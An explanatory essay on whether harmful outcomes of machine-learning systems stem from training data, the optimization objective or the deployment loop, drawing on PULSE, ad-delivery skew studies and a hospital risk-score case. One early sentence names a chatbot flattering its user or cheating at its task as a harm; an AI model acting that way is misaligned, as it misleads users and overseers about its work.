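# When harmful behavior comes from the optimization objective rather than the training data

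## Data, objective and deployment loop: three places a harm can start

Machine-learning systems sometimes treat groups of people unequally, push harmful material at their users, or behave in ways their makers did not want. These harms can start in the training data, the objective, or the deployment loop. The training data, which people often blame, are the recorded examples and labels from which a model learns, and a model that learns from lopsided records tends to give lopsided results. The objective is the quantity that engineers set every such system to maximize or minimize, such as expected clicks or a reward score. The deployment loop arises because many systems, once in use, change what people see and do, and that behavior becomes the system's next data. A remedy aimed at the wrong source may do nothing.

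"Harm" here covers a woman never being shown a job ad that men see, a feed filling up with abuse because abuse gets replies, and a chatbot flattering its user or cheating at its task. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

### The PULSE dispute

A public argument about this broke out in June 2020 over a picture of Barack Obama. Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE, a program that turns a blurry photograph of a face into a sharp one. On June 19 a Twitter user posted an easy-to-run demonstration. The next day another user gave it a pixelated but recognizable picture of Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. The actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

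A blurry image does not contain enough information to determine what the face looked like. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) builds its method around this fact. At its most extreme setting, it goes from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel corresponds to 4,096 new ones, and many different faces would shrink to the same blurry image. The program searches among the faces that a separate model, StyleGAN, can generate, rather than sharpening the input. It shrinks a candidate face, measures how much the result differs from the input, adjusts the candidate to reduce the difference, and repeats this for 100 steps. Any realistic face that shrinks correctly counts as a success, whether or not it resembles the person in the photograph.

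Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, offered an explanation on June 21: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, answered that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The online magazine The Gradient preserved the exchange, including replies from other researchers who sided with her. Yoav Goldberg wrote that systems often amplify a small bias in their data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a system trained on the whole American population could still produce mostly white faces if it minimized the average error, or more Black faces if it minimized the median error. His example seems backwards, insofar as a median follows the majority even more closely than an average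 does. But an experiment can check his general claim that the objective matters even when the data stays the same.

LeCun replied the next day that he had never said data was the only cause. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model architecture, the objective function, and how people deploy the system. Since his list included both the objective and deployment, the disagreement was about how much each cause mattered. By then the argument was mostly about tone and who was lecturing whom. At the end of the month LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter (Synced, 2020).

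### Why data is a good first suspect

LeCun based his position on a general argument as well as the one bad picture. He argued that some years earlier, engineers had designed by hand the features a model would look at, and had built their own assumptions into them. Deep-learning systems instead learn their own features from raw pixels. In his view, the choice of one general-purpose network over another does not bias the results toward people of a certain type, so the bias comes mostly from the data.

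Training data can cause harm because a model learns about a rare group only from the few examples it has of that group, and if the labels record unfair decisions, it learns to repeat them. In one of the better-known cases, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed in 2018 that commercial software was far worse at telling the gender of Black women's faces than of white men's. Stinson (2022) mostly argues against LeCun in the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, but still counts that failure as a data problem, because the training sets held too few Black and female faces.

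The PULSE team's own tests supported the same conclusion. Menon and colleagues first suspected the region of StyleGAN's space in which their program searched, but varying it had no effect, and neither did restarting the search from many random points. They also measured how often the program found a matching face. The rate was lowest for Black faces (79.2%) and highest for Latino faces (90.2%), with white faces in between (83.4%), so failed searches were unlikely to explain why the program turned faces white. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, and an earlier analysis had found that 72.6% of the faces it generated were white.

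The artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that he had used the same StyleGAN model on the same pixelated image of Obama, started the search from different random points, and got more non-white faces. This contradicts the team's finding about restarts, but neither side published counts, so it is hard to say who was right.

### Changing one part and holding the others fixed

LeCun's remark about Senegal suggests an experiment in which the system stays the same and the data changes. His critics' claim suggests keeping the data and changing the method. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021) compare the two in *Who's responsible?*, with PULSE as their motivating case. One can hold the data responsible if the same algorithm would have done better on a more representative dataset, and the algorithm if a different one would have done better on the same dataset. The same test extends to the deployment loop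 if one changes any one of the three, holds the other two fixed, and checks whether the harm changes. If it does, the part that changed was a cause, though not necessarily the only one.

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran more or less LeCun's experiment. They trained each of five sharpening methods twice, once on faces spread about evenly over seven racial categories and once on a subset that was more than 80% white, copying the mix in a widely used collection of celebrity photographs. They then blurred 1,400 new faces, 200 from each category, had each trained model reconstruct them, and used a classifier to count how often the race came out wrong.

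| Method | Wrong race, mostly white training set | Wrong race, balanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel with fairness adjustments | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, a diffusion method | 68% | 36% |

The data clearly mattered. Balanced data improved every fairness score for every method and nearly halved DDRM's errors, though the balanced set was also about four times as large, so some of the gain may come from its size. The method mattered too. On the same mostly white faces, the error rate ranged from 33% to 68% depending on the method, and even with balanced data no method passed the researchers' statistical test for fairness.

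Laszkiewicz and colleagues also gave PULSE images so blurred that they held no information about race. When trained on the mostly white set, PULSE produced almost only white faces. When trained on the balanced set, it produced no white faces, and the classifier labeled nearly every face Southeast Asian or Latino. Changing the training data did change everyone's face, as LeCun said it would, but balanced data did not produce racially balanced output.

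The rows of that table differ in their whole method, though, including the model that generates the faces. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a single generator on pictures that were 80% dogs and 20% cats, then used it with both PULSE and posterior sampling. Posterior sampling draws an answer at random from the possible originals, in proportion to how probable each one is given the blurred image.

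They also worked out why the two should differ. Suppose that 80% of all pictures show dogs, and that a picture of a cat is only twice as likely as a picture of a dog to produce even the most catlike blur. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a blur came from a dog is at least

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A program that maximizes its chance of being right will therefore answer "dog" every time. Nobody falsified the data, which match the population perfectly. Cats disappear from the answers because the objective rewards the best single guess. A program that samples answers according to their probability would answer "cat" for one in three of those most catlike blurs.

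PULSE does not calculate this rule explicitly, but it behaved much as if it did. In one test, the programs received images of 125 cats and 500 dogs as 8-by-8-pixel blurs. PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and only 10 of the dogs into cats, while posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. Both runs used the same data and generator, so the gap comes from how each program selected its output.

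Posterior sampling was fairer but less accurate, making 129 mistakes in total against 111. It still got 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs, because Jalal and colleagues had equalized the number of errors, not the rate. Some of the cats' disadvantage comes from their being rare, and changing the method did not remove that part.

### How a prediction becomes a choice

PULSE has no deployment loop, because people's reactions to the faces it generates are not fed back into StyleGAN. Social media feeds and advertising platforms do have one, and for some of them the objective is public.

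X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported. The description that X (2026) published with the May version shows how the feed gets from a user's past to the next thing on the screen:

1. The system fetches the user's history: which posts they liked, replied to or shared. Records of this kind are also what such a model learns from, and this is where data enter.
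2. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the site, and drops duplicates, old posts and blocked accounts.
3. A model predicts, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen different actions, among them a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, blocks and reports negative ones. This sum is the objective.
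5. It sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments (it marks down repeated posts by one author, for instance), and shows the top ones.
6. The user reacts, and the reaction joins the history that the system will fetch next time. This closes the loop.

Somebody chose the weights in the fourth step. X's description gives the formula without their values, but an earlier release gave some. In 2023 CSMaP, a research center at New York University, drew attention to a file in Twitter's code in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27.

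Suppose a model gives one imaginary post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, and gives a second, more provoking post a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights, the first scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.077 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29, so the provoking post ranks first. If a reply had the same weight as a retweet, which is 1, the scores would be 0.051 and 0.03, and the more likable post would rank first. The predictions are the same in both cases and could be perfectly accurate, so better data would not have changed the ranking.

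Meta describes a similar use of signals and prediction models for Facebook's Feed, which has more than 2 billion users. Advertising adds another party. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) distinguish targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, from ad delivery, in which the platform chooses which of those people see it. Whenever an eligible person opens the site, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want that person's attention, and the highest bid doesn't necessarily win. On Meta's platforms, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", a score that combines the bid, the ad's quality and the estimated action rate. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction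 of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants.

The advertiser and the platform both shape the objective. According to Meta's developer documentation, *Bidding*, advertisers pick an optimization goal, which the platform then translates into auction results. The goal can be *reach*, which means showing the ad to as many people as possible, or *conversions*, which means showing it to people who will click or buy. If men have clicked on similar ads more often than women have, a platform optimizing for conversions may show the ad mostly to men, even though the advertiser targeted both.

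Such a result is called skew, meaning that the chosen audience does not explain a demographic difference in who sees an ad or item. Skew does not by itself establish illegal discrimination, and it does not always come from the platform's predictions. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad may reach more men because more men were online that day, or because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

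The deployment loop can be short in advertising. Meta (2026) describes its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) as the foundation model behind ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions* reports that Meta built GEM to support continuous online training. A model trained this way learns from people's responses to ads it helped choose.

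Chatbots fit the same scheme less neatly. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons are the data, the score is the objective, and there is a deployment loop only if the company feeds users' reactions back into training.

### Where the lines blur

A part of a system can belong to more than one of the three categories. Labels, for example, can belong to both the data and the objective. A log entry showing that a user clicked on a post is data, but once engineers decide that the model should treat a click as the sign of a good post, the click is also part of the objective. Replacing clicks with, say, survey answers would change both.

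Logged behavior also depends on what the system showed people, since they can't click on anything else. A post ranked low gets few clicks, so it looks unpopular, and the next model learns to treat it as unpopular. The resulting data are biased, and the system's own ranking is part of the cause.

LeCun's preferred remedy can fairly be described as a change to either the data or the objective. He recommended equalizing how often each category of person appears during training, and another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this is itself an algorithmic choice. Training minimizes the average error across all examples. Including each example from a rare group four times has the same effect on that average, apart from a constant factor, as including it once and multiplying its error by four, so training minimizes the same thing either way.

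The change-one-thing test is limited on a live platform because nobody can hold the loop fixed for long. A new objective changes what people see, and within days their behavior changes the data. A short experiment keeps this effect small but will miss harms that take months to build up. To isolate the loop, a researcher can stop new user responses from reaching the model, or show some items at random and let the model learn only from those.

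The parts also interact. Balancing the faces cut DDRM's error rate by 32 percentage points but Posterior Sampling's by only 2, so no single figure gives the data's share of the errors. Yona and colleagues still propose a formal way to divide responsibility among the parts, and Sara Hooker has argued that subtle choices in a model's design can amplify biases already in the data.

Finding where a harm started does not settle who is responsible for it. Stinson separates the two questions using an example from Toronto. In 2020, school boards in the area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then were late hiring teachers for the last classes. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The records were correct, but the boards had used the alphabet to allocate something scarce. Stinson thinks it is hard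 to say whether they should have foreseen the problem. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, was less forgiving about PULSE. She told The Verge that, wherever the white faces came from, the negligence of not testing for them was "astounding".

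## How accurate data can still give unequal outcomes

Suppose an advertising platform must show one of two ads to each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. One advertises a job, and 2.2% of the men and 2.0% of the women would click on it. The other sells something, and 2.1% of each group would click on it. Both advertisers bid the same amount per click, and the platform's estimates of the click rates are exact.

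To get the most clicks, the platform shows the job ad to all the men, because their click rate is 2.2% for that ad and 2.1% for the other one. It shows all the women the other ad, because their click rate is 2.0% for the job ad and 2.1% for the other one. It can expect 22 clicks from the men and 21 from the women, or 43 in total. If it showed each ad to half the men and half the women, it could expect 21 clicks on each ad, or 42 in total. The platform therefore keeps the job ad from all 1,000 women to gain one expected click, about 2% of the total.

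The data in this example is accurate. Men are slightly more likely to click, and a bigger sample would show the same difference. But the roughly 20 women who would have clicked on the job ad never see it.

### Why choosing the maximum amplifies differences

When a rule picks the highest number, the size of the lead doesn't matter. Women would still never see the job ad if their click rate on it were 2.09% or even 0.1%, but all of them would see it if the rate rose to 2.11%. The platform could instead show each ad in proportion to its click rate. The job ad would then go to 51% of the men and 49% of the women, and the platform could still expect about 42 clicks.

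Similar individuals can also get unequal outcomes. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) describes two users, Alice and Bob, who are alike in most respects. If the highest bid always wins the auction, Alice can still see one ad and Bob a completely different one. In the paper's simple model, showing each user the highest-value ad also produces the most total value, so someone who checked only the total wouldn't notice a problem.

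The opening example exaggerates by treating all men as identical and all women as identical. Real platforms make a prediction for each person. Suppose men's click rates follow a bell curve around 2.2% and women's follow one around 2.0%, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The job ad then goes to 84% of the men and 16% of the women. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it goes to 58% and 42%. The rule amplifies a difference between groups more when that difference is large relative to the variation within each group. More detailed data would help women here, since a platform that knew only each user's sex would exclude them all. But even with the larger standard deviation, men are 10% more likely to click and 38% more likely to see the ad.

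### What equal exposure costs

*Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) measured skewed ad delivery on Facebook even for ads aimed at inclusive audiences, but outsiders can't change a platform's objective to test its effect. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) simulated a platform instead. The simulated platform decides, for each user, whether to show an ad for something valuable such as a job or a home. Let *p* be the probability that the user clicks, α the payment for a click, and β what the platform would earn by showing something else. The platform shows the ad when α × *p* is greater than β, or equivalently when *p* is greater than β/α. The simulation assumes that the platform knows every *p* exactly, so prediction errors can't explain the results.

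In one scenario, the men had an average click probability of 4.8%, and the researchers lowered the women's average in steps from 4.8% to 0.5%. They sampled 1,000 men and 1,000 women each time and repeated every run 30 times. Showing the ad to equal shares of men and women cost the platform nothing when the averages were equal. At the widest gap, it cost the platform 4% of what it would otherwise have earned from the slots in which the ad competed.

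Statistical parity, which requires that equal shares of men and women see an ad, is only one standard of fairness. If 10% of men and 5% of women will click on an ad, a perfect classifier shows it to exactly those people, so men see it at twice the rate women do. To equalize the shares, the platform has to show the ad to women who won't click or withhold it from men who will, and either makes the classifier perform worse. The perfect classifier does meet two other standards. Equality of opportunity requires that, among people who would click, equal shares of men and women see the ad. Predictive parity requires that, among people who see the ad, equal shares of men and women click. In the simulation, meeting either of these two standards cost the platform roughly 0.01%.

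So whether an accurate system counts as unfair depends partly on the standard. For job ads, there is a good argument for equal shares, because someone who doesn't know about a job can't apply. The platform in the opening example also fails equality of opportunity, since all 22 men who would click see the ad and none of the 20 women who would click do.

In this simulation, maximizing passed a large difference in click rates between men and women on to the outcome without amplifying it much. With the click probabilities that Baumann and colleagues chose, about 16% of the men and 1.7% of the women see the ad at the widest gap, a ratio of roughly nine to one. Their average click rates differ by about the same ratio.

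Unequal exposure can arise even when men and women have identical click rates. In another scenario, the platform could earn more by showing women something else, as happens when other advertisers pay extra to reach them, so it showed the ad mostly to men. When the researchers required equal shares, the platform's most profitable response was sometimes to stop showing the ad to men without showing it to any more women, which philosophers call leveling down. Requiring the platform to keep total views constant prevented this, but cost the platform more.

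These costs come from invented populations, and they grew when the researchers widened the gap in click rates. However, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, designed an auction with fairness constraints and tested it on real bids from Yahoo! data. Each advertiser could reach different types of user evenly and the platform lost little revenue, which gives some support to the idea that fairness can be cheap.

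### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

An advertiser who pays per click is buying clicks. But engineers often can't measure what they care about, so they train the model on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy label. A model can predict the proxy equally well for every group and still fail one of them if the proxy relates to the real goal differently for that group.

The standard example is a program that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It scored patients by using the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that expensive patients need the most help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the program at a large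 academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

Outside researchers rarely get to see a commercial system's inputs, objective and scores together with what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of these for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients who received the same score.

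The score predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, they also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

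Both findings can be true because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include transportation, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

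"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated the size of the problem by simulating a swap. It replaced healthier white patients above the enrollment cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's patients, changing only the label each model had to predict, and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

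| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top group | Black patients in its top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the aim is to save money. None of the models came close to the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation sorted patients by their actual health, which the models had to predict.

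The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, predictors and training process, but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

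Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate doctors enrolled patients from that band, would have made that share 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

People disagree about whether to call this a data problem. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as changing the data, specifically the labels. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* also treats the case as evidence that training data can be a source of bias, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) calls the use of cost a flawed design choice. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since a label is part of both the data and the objective.

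Changing only the target removed most of the measured bias, so the choice of target was a cause. Unequal spending was also a cause, because cost would have been a much better proxy for medical need if equally sick patients had received equal care. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the cost records were accurate and a model that predicted them perfectly would have had the same problem.

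### Changing how the model trains

One can also keep the same label and change the criteria for a good set of predictions. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) used records of 43,303 university students to predict grades in the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) all predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women.

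A model can make different errors for two groups even when its records are accurate. A model that sees only exam scores has to predict the same grade for a man and a woman with identical scores. If women earn better grades than men with the same scores, the prediction that minimizes the average squared error falls between the two groups' average grades, so on average it is too high for the men and too low for the women.

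Thomas and colleagues still minimized error, but they also required that, with a probability of about 95%, the average errors for men and women be within 0.05 grade points of each other. Models trained this way on data from the same students did not show the large gap. Telling the model each applicant's sex would also reduce the gap, so the gap depended on the available information as well as the objective. But the university would not have needed to collect new exam or grade data.

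Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that some engineering choices that seem unrelated to fairness change how often a model is wrong about rare groups, even when the data stay the same. Her examples include how long a model trains, whether engineers compress it, and whether they use differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the model about a single person in the training set.

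If a group makes up 2% of the examples and the model's error rate for that group rises from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. An engineer watching the average could easily miss or accept that increase.

Each of the three choices can cause this kind of loss:

- **Training length.** A model usually picks up common patterns first, since they reduce the average error fastest. Stopping early can leave it with a poor grasp of rare ones.
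- **Compression.** Engineers often shrink a model by deleting the connections that seem to matter least. A connection that matters only for 2% of cases looks unimportant by that standard.
- **Differential privacy.** The usual method caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise. A large group has enough examples for the noise to average out, and a small group may not.

Hooker wants researchers to stop assuming that a model neutrally reflects its dataset. She says that recognizing that design affects harm also lets them use remedies that are less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* reports that she thinks a data fix requires engineers to know in advance which sensitive attributes are involved in the harm and to have complete, reliable labels for them. In practice, engineers rarely have both this knowledge and the labels.

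Her case is convincing, but it differs less from the data explanation than the title suggests, because all three mechanisms need a group that is rare in the data. If engineers could collect as many examples of that group as of any other, compression and early stopping would affect groups less unequally. Rarity and design produce the errors together, and changing either one can reduce them.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers working on bias in health care have concentrated on adjusting models, optimization and decision thresholds and have made few serious attempts to fix the datasets. They propose a way to measure bias in the data directly.

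### An experiment that mostly blamed the data

The strongest experimental evidence for the data explanation comes from Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*. They asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's scores on a standardized math test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each program then predicted scores for 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

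The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data with realistic gaps in who had been included, and another received data without those gaps. The other two groups received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. The researchers varied how much the engineers stood to gain from doing well, and tested each program on pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

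In the study, biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Women, members of minorities, and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased programs than other engineers. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood and used the technical advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

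Cowgill and colleagues give no percentage for "mostly". They found that one-third of the *benefit of better data* came through the engineers' behavior. Engineers with good data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives, apparently because an extra hour of work achieved more. The one-third figure is not the programmers' share of the blame. Dividing the blame into shares takes a separate method, such as the Extended Shapley approach that Yona and colleagues propose.

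This is good evidence against the idea that biased models come mainly from biased programmers. It is much weaker evidence about objectives, because the experiment did not vary them. Every engineer had to predict the same outcome, a test score that the researchers could check, rather than a proxy for it. No one had to use the predictions to choose between people, as an ad auction does. Also, about 80% of the engineers did the task as graded homework for a machine-learning bootcamp, although the rest were experienced freelancers.

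When the target is sound and the goal is accuracy, an unrepresentative sample is arguably a serious problem that good intentions don't solve. The hospital program had a different problem, which was that it ranked patients by cost. It could still have done so with a perfectly representative sample.

### When biased records produce the opposite bias

Biased records don't always produce the same bias in a model trained on them. Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the more favorably a model trained on the resulting records treats that group. They call this bias reversal.

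The main example is police searches. An officer estimates the probability that a pedestrian is carrying contraband and searches the person if that probability is above some threshold. A prejudiced officer uses a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. Officers also notice things that never enter the records, such as nervous behavior. A data scientist later trains a model to predict contraband, but can use only data on the people officers searched, because nobody knows what the others were carrying.

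An example with made-up numbers shows how the reversal works. Suppose half of all pedestrians seem calm and half seem nervous, and that 5% of the calm ones and 25% of the nervous ones carry contraband. These figures are the same for Black and white people, so 15% of each group carries it. Officers search white pedestrians when the probability of finding contraband is at least 20%, so they search only the nervous ones. They search Black pedestrians when it is at least 5%, so they search everyone in that group.

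In the records, 25% of the searched white pedestrians had contraband, but only 15% of the searched Black pedestrians did. A model with no data on nervousness will estimate a risk of 25% for white people and 15% for Black people. If the police used the model to search anyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more, they would search every white pedestrian and no Black ones. If the officers had been unprejudiced, they would have searched only nervous people of both races, and the model would have estimated 25% for everyone.

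Rambachan and Roth prove the general version. As officers' prejudice increases, the model's estimate for Black pedestrians with any given set of recorded characteristics never rises and may fall, while its estimate for white pedestrians stays the same. The proof depends on three conditions:

1. The outcome is known only for people the decision-maker selected, as with searches, loans or hiring.
2. The decision-maker discriminates by applying a different threshold to one group, as if searching its members had an extra payoff.
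3. The decision-maker uses relevant information that the records don't contain.

The reversal also depends on what the data scientist asks the model to predict. With the same officers and the same pedestrians, different targets give very different estimates:

| What the model predicts | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people who were searched | 15% | 25% |
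| Whether an officer would search the person | 100% | 50% |
| Contraband, assuming that people who weren't searched had none | 15% | 12.5% |

Only the target in the first row reverses the bias. If the model learns to imitate the officers, it copies their prejudice. If the data scientist fills in the missing outcomes with zeros, white pedestrians look safer only because officers searched fewer of them. Rambachan and Roth show that both alternatives can produce the familiar "bias in, bias out" pattern.

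The theorem does not cover false records. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the labels are biased, and the model can learn that bias. Discrimination based on stereotypes, or caused by officers judging one group less precisely than another, may also give different results. The theorem's conditions can also fail in ordinary commercial use. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly train it on recruiters' past decisions rather than on how well hires performed, so a recruiter's prejudice carries over into the model.

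## Ad experiments that separated the platform's choices from the advertiser's

A platform that maximizes clicks can, in theory, keep a job ad from women even when its data are accurate. To find out whether real platforms do this, researchers have bought ads and recorded who saw them.

When an ad reaches more men than women, the cause could be the advertiser's targeting, who was online, competing bids or the platform's own predictions. Early studies could detect a skew but not identify its cause. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney reported that a background-check company's ads appeared more often after Google searches for names associated with African Americans. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, quote her as answering "We don't yet know" to her own question of whether the company, Google or society was at fault.

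### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

Marketing professors Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). The ad read "Information about STEM careers" and showed a picture representing those fields. The site ran it on Facebook in 191 countries, with a separate campaign for each, and made every man and woman over 18 eligible to see it. The site offered at most 20 cents per click. In 29 mostly wealthy countries, the ad didn't reach 5,000 viewers within a week at that price, so the site raised its limit to as much as 60 cents.

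Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, a difference of 28%. Among people aged 35 to 44, it showed the ad to men 45% more often than to women. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did, so view counts understate the gap in how many men and women it reached.

Lambrecht and Tucker looked for the cause by elimination. Lack of interest among women seemed an unlikely explanation, since women clicked on the ad in 0.167% of their views and men in only 0.131% of theirs. Women also didn't use Facebook less than men. In the United States, they made up 54% of its users and were more active.

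The researchers also tested whether Facebook had learned local prejudices about women and work. They compared countries on four World Bank measures of women's employment, schooling and legal equality, and none of them predicted the gap in the number of people reached. The test was fairly weak because each measure was missing for more than half of the countries, and the researchers counted those countries as scoring low. When they repeated the analysis with views instead of people, two of the measures did predict the gap, which was larger where more women worked and smaller where more girls went to secondary school.

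The click rates are also weak evidence of interest, because they come only from people to whom Facebook chose to show the ad. If it had chosen the most interested women and a broader range of men, women would have clicked more often even if women in general cared less about STEM careers. A small survey helps a little. Lambrecht and Tucker asked 75 men and 77 women how likely they would be to click on the ad, on a scale from 1 to 5. The men averaged 2.05 and the women 2.11.

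### Why women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker favor price as the explanation. At the time, Facebook suggested how much to bid for each age group and sex, and its suggestions averaged 45 cents per click. The suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, and 10 to 12 cents higher for women between 25 and 44 than for men of the same age.

Other advertisers had a reason to pay that much. Data from an online retailer that had run identical ads for men and women showed that women who clicked were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping carts. Retailers will therefore pay more to show ads to women, and the careers site, which bid the same for everyone, lost to them.

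Women can lose out in this way even if they like the ad more. At the click rates in the test, a bid of 20 cents per click is worth 26 cents to the platform for every thousand views by men and 33 cents for every thousand by women. Suppose that the best competing ad is worth 25 cents per thousand views by men and 40 cents per thousand by women. The careers ad then wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. (The competing prices are invented.)

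The price explanation can still hold even though the careers site paid almost the same average price per click for men (12.086 cents) and women (12.087 cents). The site set the same maximum bid for both sexes, so it lost the auctions for women who were more expensive to reach, and the average leaves those auctions out. This explanation, from the paper, is better than the one Tucker gives in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, which reports her as saying that such small differences can add up.

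Lambrecht and Tucker then spent between $100 and $181 on similar ads on each of three other platforms, in the United States only.

| Platform | Views by women | Views by men | Women's click rate | Men's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | not reported | not reported |

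Men saw the ad more often than women on all three platforms. The gap was by far the largest on Instagram, the only one where men were known to click more, so predicted clicks may well have added to the effect of price there.

An advertiser who wants to reach equal numbers of men and women could run a separate campaign for each and spend more on the women's. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this on Facebook, which rejected the ad because its rules don't let job advertisers exclude either sex. The rule, meant to prevent discrimination by advertisers, also kept Lambrecht and Tucker from correcting a skew they hadn't asked for.

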